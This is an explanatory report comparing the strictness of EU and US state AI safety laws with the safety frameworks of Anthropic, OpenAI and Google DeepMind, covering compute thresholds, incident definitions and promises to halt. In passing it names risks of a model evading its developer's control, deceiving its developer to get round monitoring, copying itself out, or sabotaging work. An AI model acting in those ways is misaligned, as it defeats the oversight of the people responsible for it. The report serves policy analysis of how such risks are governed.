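# How strict national AI safety standards are compared with the safety frameworks of leading AI developers

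## National standards, company frameworks and what stringency means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build these models work under two sets of safety rules, national standards and company frameworks. A national standard is any safety requirement, binding or voluntary, that a public authority sets or endorses, including those in EU law and US state laws. A company framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both sets deal mostly with the same few dangers: models that help people build biological or chemical weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control.

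National standards and company frameworks developed together, which complicates any comparison of their strictness. Companies wrote the first frameworks before any law required them. Governments then got more companies to promise frameworks, and legislators later made them mandatory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, describes a "coevolution between governments and companies". The most demanding state bills failed, including California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Milder bills that mirrored what companies already did became law. A law may therefore resemble a company's framework only because legislators started from the framework.

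### Company frameworks since 2023

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI adopted one later that year, and Google DeepMind followed. Of the companies that signed the safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, only these three already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

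On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the companies, including Zhipu.ai of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. A looser passage says their approaches "may evolve in the future" as long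 as they explain the changes publicly. In the press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

Four more companies joined later, which makes twenty; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions on 7 February 2025. The Paris deadline seems to have worked on most of the signatories. METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks that March, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, date more than half of the twelve to 2025. The December edition of the survey, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), still has twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original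 sixteen signatories are missing from that list, namely IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. (They may have published something else on safety. METR does not count it as a framework of this type.)

The latest published count of company safety frameworks appears to be twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks, also covers twelve. Since then, the changes have been to the frameworks' contents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. A count of voluntary frameworks is also less meaningful than it was, because California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

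Most frameworks have the same basic structure, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a set of "if-then commitments": if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer applies certain safeguards. For biological weapons, for example, the company begins with a scenario of how the harm could occur, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree using the model to make and release a pathogen. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, of May 2025, the threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

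Next the company tests the model. It has to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test could make a dangerous model appear to fall below the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company tightens security around the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and filters and monitors the model's use. If those safeguards fall short, the company doesn't release the model, and under some frameworks it also stops development.

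Developers have applied the "then" part of if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models without proof that the models would help someone create a biological weapon, because the companies' own tests could not rule it out.

By METR's count, all twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards and include a procedure for changing the framework, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight contain conditions for halting development.

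### Three kinds of national standard

National standards differ most clearly in legal force. The EU AI Act is binding law, and so are the three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers covered by these laws must comply even if they have made no voluntary commitments.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta has declined. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, as METR explains in a guide updated in July 2026. The Code is therefore less optional than "voluntary" suggests, at least for a company that wants to sell in Europe and would rather not devise its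 own way to prove compliance.

Other guidance is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without breaking any law. This group includes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, under which at least twenty developers have published reports on how they manage risk. It also includes the US federal scheme of June 2026, which lets companies give the government access to models before release. The Seoul commitments fit best in this group because, although two governments secured and announced them, no authority can penalise a signatory that breaks them.

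The dates in the table come mainly from METR and CSIS.

| Instrument | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | Voluntary company pledge, endorsed by governments |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Act in force 2024; duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Binding law |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act |
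| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 2025 | Voluntary guidance |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework | 2025 | Voluntary reporting |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 | Binding law |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in effect 1 January 2027 | Binding law, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | In effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Binding law, not yet in effect |
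| US federal scheme for access before release | June 2026 | Voluntary |

### Six questions about strictness

Stringency is how much a rule demands of the people under it. Legal force is only one part of that. A binding law can demand very little, and a company can promise a great deal. Six questions bring out the parts:

1. Whom does the rule cover? The laws pick out developers by the computation they use in training and, in the US states, by revenue as well. A company framework covers one company.
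2. How much does it demand? A developer that must describe its security has an easier task than one that must reach a stated level of security.
3. How precisely does it say so? xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative for the sake of flexibility. Outsiders can more easily tell when a company has crossed a numerical line, though a precise number can still be a lax one.
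4. How much discretion does it leave? This differs from precision. xAI's framework outlines quantitative thresholds "that xAI may utilize", so the number can be exact and its use optional.
5. Who checks? For company frameworks the answer is mostly the company, since no standardised external audits exist, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. SB 315 will require an independent audit each year, but the auditor will check whether the developer followed its procedures and will not judge whether its models are safe.
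6. What does a breach cost? A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise risks its reputation. Under a law it may face a fine too.

Which of two rules is stricter often depends on the measure. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules are broader than any US state law because they cover smaller models and include risks and types of harm that the state laws omit. But Illinois, unlike the EU, requires a yearly outside audit.

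### Strictness on paper and strictness in effect

Economists have tried for decades to measure how strict pollution rules are, because they wanted to know whether strict rules drive away investment and jobs. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, name four obstacles. The first is multidimensionality, since a government regulates many pollutants in many ways and may be stricter on some than on others. The second is simultaneity, meaning that cause runs in both directions. Strict rules reduce pollution, but heavy pollution also leads to strict rules, so dirty air in a strictly regulated city does not show that the rules failed. The third is industrial composition, since a state with many steelworks will have high compliance costs even if its rules are no tougher than its neighbour's. The fourth is capital vintage, the age of the equipment, since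 regulators often go easier on old plants than on new ones.

The obstacles apply roughly to AI as well. The six questions correspond to the many dimensions of stringency. Simultaneity arises because the companies with the most capable models have the most reason to adopt heavy safeguards and also attract the most regulation, so heavy safeguards at such a company do not prove that a rule produced them. The mix of developers matters because a threshold for dangerous abilities constrains a company at the frontier but barely affects one two years behind. Vintage matters because the state laws require a public report when a developer deploys a new or substantially updated frontier model, and that duty does not apply to an older model that nobody updates.

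How strict a rule looks on paper can differ widely from its effect. In *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, Levinson (1999) measured what environmental rules cost firms in each US state after adjusting for the state's mix of industries. States that environmental organisations rated more highly for their efforts tended to impose lower costs. Neither measure is obviously the right one, since a high cost may reflect a clumsy rule as easily as a protective one. Levinson built the index partly because the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicly expressed concern about states that lagged in enforcing federal standards. The text of those standards was the same in every state, but enforcement differed.

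The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies?* (2016) shows how to reduce all this to one score with some care. It defines stringency as the explicit or implicit cost that policy puts on harmful behaviour. It scores each instrument, such as a carbon tax or an emission limit for power plants, from 0 (the country has no such instrument) to 6. It then averages the scores in stages with equal weights, so that market-based policies make up half of the total and standards and research subsidies make up the other half.

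The OECD admits that the result simplifies a multidimensional reality, but the country rankings change little under other weights. Countries with higher scores also tend to emit less carbon per unit of GDP, though the rank correlation is a modest −0.41. A single score can therefore be of some use where its parts share a unit. Pollution rules share one, a price on damage, but nobody has a price for a skipped risk assessment.

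Without a common unit, averaging scores can mislead as well as lose detail. Suppose someone scores AI rules from 0 to 6 on each of the six questions, with 6 the strictest. Rule A gets 6 on coverage, demand, precision and discretion, and 0 on checking and consequences for a breach, so its average is 24/6 = 4. Rule B gets 3 on everything, so its average is 3. Rule A ranks as stricter even though nobody checks it and nothing happens to a company that breaks it. The average lets high scores on other questions make up for missing enforcement, which they don't do in practice. Multiplying the scores would give Rule A zero, which is closer to the truth but too harsh on rules that companies follow out of habit or conviction.

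### When a requirement binds in practice

A requirement binds in practice when it makes a developer act differently from how it would have acted without it. For that, four things have to be true at once:

1. The requirement covers the developer.
2. It demands more than the developer would do anyway.
3. The developer cannot waive it.
4. A breach is likely to come to light and to cost the developer something.

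Coverage is the simplest of these. The Seoul commitments put no duty on a company that never signed them, however dangerous its models.

The condition about what a developer would do anyway is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. A legal duty to publish a framework could change little at Anthropic, which had published one since 2023, but a lot at a company that had none. There is some evidence that the laws have had an effect. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. The timing is only suggestive, because companies also rewrite frameworks when their models improve. Fuller frameworks may not require more of the companies that write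 them, either. The institute added that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

A company can waive a commitment openly, by revising its framework, or quietly, through how it interprets the wording. All twelve frameworks have a procedure for revision, and some such procedure is sensible while the science of testing is young. A revision can tighten a promise as well as loosen it. But if a company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise constrains only a company that was already willing to keep it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, from the same index, that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Where a framework calls for "appropriate" safeguards,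 a company can weaken them without a revision, because it decides what is appropriate.

Under the condition about breach, a developer that thinks only of its own interest gains from complying only if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that someone discovers the breach, *L* is what the developer then loses in fines, lawsuits and customers, and *C* is what it saves by ignoring the requirement. With invented figures, a 5% chance of losing 100 million dollars is an expected loss of 5 million, which will not deter a company that gains 20 million by releasing a model a month early. A 50% chance of the same loss would be enough to deter it. Real companies also comply for other reasons, including the convictions of their staff, so the calculation gives the least compliance to expect from them.

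The record on earlier voluntary promises is consistent with this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies kept such promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can check an image for a watermark, but they can't see how well a company guards its servers. Visibility may not be the whole explanation, because strong security against skilled thieves is also expensive, so securing model weights combined a high *C* with a low *p*.

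## Which developers, models and dangers are covered

Legislators chose training computation as the test for which models a law covers, because a company can apply it before building the model. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used in training gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be. Companies don't need such a test in their own frameworks because they decide which of their models and which dangers to include.

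### Computation and revenue

The three state laws share their main numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages. If the first training run takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word.

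A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts to train such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with hardly any sales of its own is therefore large if its parent company's revenue exceeds that threshold. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes large only in January 2028.

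Most duties fall on large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering such things as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or a risk assessment, and it can't be fined for breaking the duties it does have, because all three legislatures limited the fines to large frontier developers. CSIS describes SB 53 as if developers below the revenue limit had no duties, which misstates the law's text but is close to how it works in practice.

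The revenue limit was lower for most of the time SB 53 was before the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last weeks before the governor signed the bill, records that legislators raised the limit from 100 million to 500 million dollars to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

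These changes fit poorly with Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill targeted. SB 1047 covered some fine-tuned models from 10^25 FLOP. The law he signed a year later has no such lower tier and adds the revenue test, so his objection applies more strongly to it. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

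According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered cheap models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had caused alarm in January 2025 with R1, a capable model that reportedly cost only $6 million. Legislators later dropped the clause. It would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways, but the final text has no other provision that would cover such models.

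The EU sets its limit ten times lower and has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and applies its strictest duties, once training passes 10^25 FLOP. From 10^23 FLOP, a developer has the lighter duties of documenting the model and having a copyright policy. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the 10^25 limit or add one below it. The power to add models addresses Newsom's objection better than anything in the state laws, though it leaves developers below the limit less sure which duties will apply to them.

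State and EU rules can cover developers based elsewhere. New York's *S. 8828*, the Senate version of the RAISE amendment, limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. One interpretation, in a summary of the Illinois law on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, is that all three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. The EU's duties likewise apply to models on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

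A company's framework applies only to its own models, but it can cover more of them than national standards do. It can apply to a model because of what the model can do, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, so a small model with a dangerous ability can still be covered. But the company also chooses which abilities to look for.

### Disputed dates and details

Published summaries of the state laws contradict one another, partly because New York replaced the text of its law after the governor signed it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the original signature to 19 December 2025 and the amendment to 27 March 2026. Anyone who relies on the December version will get details of the amended law wrong.

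SB 53's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to METR and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), not January 2027, as CSIS states. CSIS may have confused it with the statute's deadline for the state agencies' first annual reports, which is 1 January 2027. The Illinois bill requires ordinary incident reports within 72 hours, as METR states, but CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days. CSIS also warns that auditors could face penalties in Illinois, but the bill's penalty section names only large frontier developers.

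METR is less reliable on New York. Its table lists the RAISE Act's obligations as the same as California's, except that New York requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. This implies that the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers, as California's law does. The amended act does not, and CSIS is right to call that a gap.

### How many models pass the limits

CSIS counted covered models using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation went into notable models. In May 2026 Epoch listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's strictest tier covers about eighteen models and the state laws cover three. CSIS concludes that in practice the state laws would apply only to OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok.

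That count is almost certainly too low. Developers seldom publish their training computation, so Epoch has to estimate it from public information, such as the hardware and the length of the training run. Where too little is public, the model is missing from the count, however large it is. None of the three listed models is from Anthropic or Google, yet METR names both companies among those that the state laws govern. The laws also apply from the start of training, when outsiders may not know that a model exists. Three is therefore best read as a lower bound, provided Epoch's estimates for those three models are about right.

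The undercount matters less to developers, who know their own totals and can tell whether the law applies, than to outsiders such as journalists and rivals, who mostly can't. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with both New York and Illinois, and each state must publish a list of those that have filed. The lists will name companies, not models, but they should show whether the state laws cover two developers or ten. That number will probably grow. Mondaq's summary cites an unattributed projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Because the compute threshold is fixed, the laws will eventually cover models well behind the frontier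 unless legislators raise it.

### Four developers compared

A firm with $300 million in revenue might train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the EU limit, so the strictest tier of the AI Act applies if the firm offers the model in Europe. It is also half the state limit, so if the firm has trained nothing larger, it is not a frontier developer under the state laws, which then require neither a framework nor the short report from it. If the firm also stays out of Europe, the only constraint on how it handles severe risks is its own policy, which it is not required to have.

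The table compares this firm (first row) with three others. It assumes that each firm sells in the EU and all three states, that the model is the largest it has trained, and that the state laws are fully in effect.

| Training computation | Revenue last year | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 300 million dollars | Strictest tier | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 300 million dollars | Strictest tier | Short report and incident reports; no framework, and no fines for skipping the reports |
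| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 billion dollars | Strictest tier | All duties |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 billion dollars | Two lighter duties, unless the AI Office adds the model | No duties |

The second row is the hardest to defend. Its model is as large as the third row's and could be just as dangerous, and the firm has less money to spend on safety. A firm that can pay for 2 × 10^26 FLOP is not a small business in the ordinary sense, whatever its revenue, so it is hard to justify sparing it on the grounds that heavy paperwork might crush a small competitor.

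The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. That may be true of the duties the laws impose, but for coverage it is true only in the third row of the table.

### Which dangers count

All of these laws and the EU's Code of Practice cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories to the Code are also expected to assess harmful manipulation. The state laws list three things a model might do: give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

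The state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a condition the Code does not have. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital is supervising it, so the state laws seem not to cover that attack, even if the criminal could not have carried it out alone. For weapons, however, the state laws do count help that a model gives to a human.

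The Code covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to mislead voters on a large scale, but none of the state laws do. CSIS also lists risks to fundamental rights as covered by the EU, while METR lists only the four risks named in the Code. Both lists are defensible, because the AI Act's general definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights.

Several company frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also cover automated AI research, which neither the state laws nor the Code's four categories list as a separate danger. The worry is that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that safeguards and oversight fall behind. Because this harms nobody directly, it fits poorly in a statute that defines danger by deaths and damage, though the laws could still cover it as a route to loss of control. A company that lists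 it separately has to look for it earlier, before a model evades human control.

The state laws limit a large developer's freedom to choose which dangers its framework covers. The developer has to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, so a framework that dealt only with biological weapons would no longer be enough. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state's bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks.

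### How large the harm has to be

The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, through one of the listed acts, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. CSIS and the Assembly committee's synopsis both mention deaths but omit injuries. A chemical release that killed five people and seriously injured sixty would exceed the 50-person threshold only because injuries count.

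The harm must also arise "from a single incident", but the text doesn't settle whether a coordinated campaign is one incident or many. If a model, acting alone, robbed a thousand firms of 2 million dollars each, the total would be 2 billion dollars, twice the limit. But if a court treated each theft as a separate incident, none would come close to the limit. Falls in share prices do not count as damage, nor does harm from information that people could already find in much the same form outside an AI model.

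The EU AI Act centres on systemic risk, which it defines as a risk that comes from the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can result from the models' wide reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much wider than the states' and much vaguer, with no minimum number of casualties. A developer can more easily dispute whether its model has a "significant impact" than whether a harm meets the states' threshold of more than 50 people.

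Under the EU rules, developers must report a "serious incident" after it happens. The definition includes the death of one person, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. The closer match in the state laws is the "critical safety incident", rather than the definition of catastrophe that CSIS uses for comparison to show how wide the EU rules are. A critical safety incident has a far lower bar than catastrophe. For example, if a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is hurt, the developer must report it.

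On a like-for-like comparison, the EU's definition of a serious incident is still broader in most respects than the three states' definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights counts in the EU even if nobody is hurt, while in the states it must lead to death or injury. The states go further in one respect, because they count a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Neither CSIS nor METR lists anything equivalent among the EU's serious incidents.

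### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Some of the listed dangers can arise without a release. Thieves can steal the model's weights, the model can evade control inside the company's own systems, and automated AI research would mostly happen inside the company.

The state laws cover unreleased models because they define a frontier model by its training, not its release. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the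 alternative schedule and informs the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

The public sees little of this. California legislators removed internal-use assessments from the disclosure requirements late in the bill's progress, and in all three states the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they deploy the model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

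Whether a limited release counts as deployment therefore depends on its purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and instead gave access to a limited set of vetted organisations. The developer of a frontier model must publish a report if such organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software, but not if they have it mainly to test the model itself.

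EU coverage of internal use is less clear. METR describes the AI Act's duties as applying to a developer whose model "is or will be deployed in the EU", so the duties can begin before release. The Code also requires security measures against a model copying itself out of the company. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that a company keeps for its own research and never sells therefore appears to fall outside the Act, even if it is the company's most capable. The state laws are stricter for such a model, despite their higher computation threshold.

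Company frameworks also differ in when they apply. Some can halt development, so they cover a model before any customer has it, while others govern only release and don't cover internal use.

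## Danger thresholds and promises to stop

Once developers know what a model can do, they mostly decide for themselves whether the danger is acceptable. They set the capability thresholds, judge whether a model has reached one, and judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Several have promised to stop if the safeguards fall short, though the best-known promise now depends on what competitors do.

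### Why a threshold is not a limit on risk

A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk someone will accept, for instance a maximum yearly chance of a given harm. Aviation regulators' risk tolerance is that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A comparable rule for AI might be that a model may cause an attack that kills more than 50 people at most once every 10,000 years.

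To apply such a rule, a developer would need an estimate like this one, which uses invented figures. Two hundred people a year seriously try to build a weapon with the model's help. Safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in a thousand of the rest carries out an attack. That makes 200 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.002 attacks a year, or one every 500 years, which is twenty times the limit. But nobody knows what fraction of the people who get past the safeguards would carry out an attack. If it were one in 100,000, the same model would pass easily. The best argument for thresholds based on abilities is that developers can at least test for those, whereas the result here depends on a guess.

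A threshold determines when a model needs safeguards but not how good they have to be. The companies describe that standard in qualitative terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely.

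So a lot depends on who judges the argument. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

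These two companies' documents are fairly clear about who decides, so the Future of Life Institute's complaint that frameworks are unclear on this doesn't really apply to them. But the people who decide have a conflict of interest, because they also have a product to sell.

### The current thresholds

Anthropic's framework has four danger thresholds, while OpenAI's has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and appears to still be current, although the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.

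| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training. Anthropic keeps or improves its present filters, access controls and security. | High: the model gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI needs strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release. |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for scarce world-class experts. Anthropic extends protections of at least the present strength to more kinds of use. | Critical: the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help. OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards. |
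| Cyberattacks | No threshold. | High: the model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. OpenAI needs strong security and safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour. Critical: the model exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack. Halt, as above. |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic runs ambitious security projects, logs its critical development work and gets an outside review of its risk report. | High: the effect equals a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. OpenAI needs strong security. Critical: research is fully automated. Halt, as above. |
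| Sabotage by the model itself | The model has enough access and ability that serious sabotage is plausible. Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk and its monitoring. | No threshold of its own. OpenAI studies the abilities involved and takes them into account in its safeguards. |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets them for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. Each level has a recommended security standard. Before a general release, the company must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. For automated AI research, it applies the same review to large internal deployments.

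The empty cell for cyberattacks in Anthropic's column is surprising, because Anthropic held Mythos back from the public over the model's ability to carry them out. A company can evidently be careful without a threshold, but since Anthropic had none for cyberattacks, a general release would not have violated one.

Anthropic and OpenAI both set numerical thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the earlier rate of progress. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. The baselines differ, but progress would probably pass Anthropic's threshold first. Anthropic would then have to do more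 security work and monitoring and get an outside review, whereas OpenAI would have to halt at its threshold, so neither company is stricter in every respect.

In July Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI brings it back up to the old rate, the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

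OpenAI and Anthropic focus on larger disasters than the state laws do. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Anthropic focuses on threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it expressly declines to adopt SB 53's definition, which it handles in separate compliance documents. A model that might help someone kill 200 people is therefore a catastrophic risk under California law but falls below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The state laws are stricter here, and their dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's.

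OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented in May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The document lists harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, as the Code expects. The Preparedness Framework has no such tier because OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The Code seems to have led OpenAI to include in a written framework a risk it had chosen to handle elsewhere.

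### What the laws leave to the developer

SB 53 only requires large frontier developers to describe their thresholds. The Code goes further by requiring a signatory to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory must also justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding, which can mean holding the model back or withdrawing it.

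The Code contains a rule for stopping, which SB 53 does not, but each signatory writes its own criteria. The European Commission can, in principle, overrule a signatory's judgement that a danger is acceptable, because the AI Act lets it order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

Neither the three state laws nor the EU's rules set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely it may be. If a developer concluded that its model carried a 1% yearly chance of such a catastrophe, and its own framework allowed that risk, it could publish the estimate and release the model without breaking SB 53.

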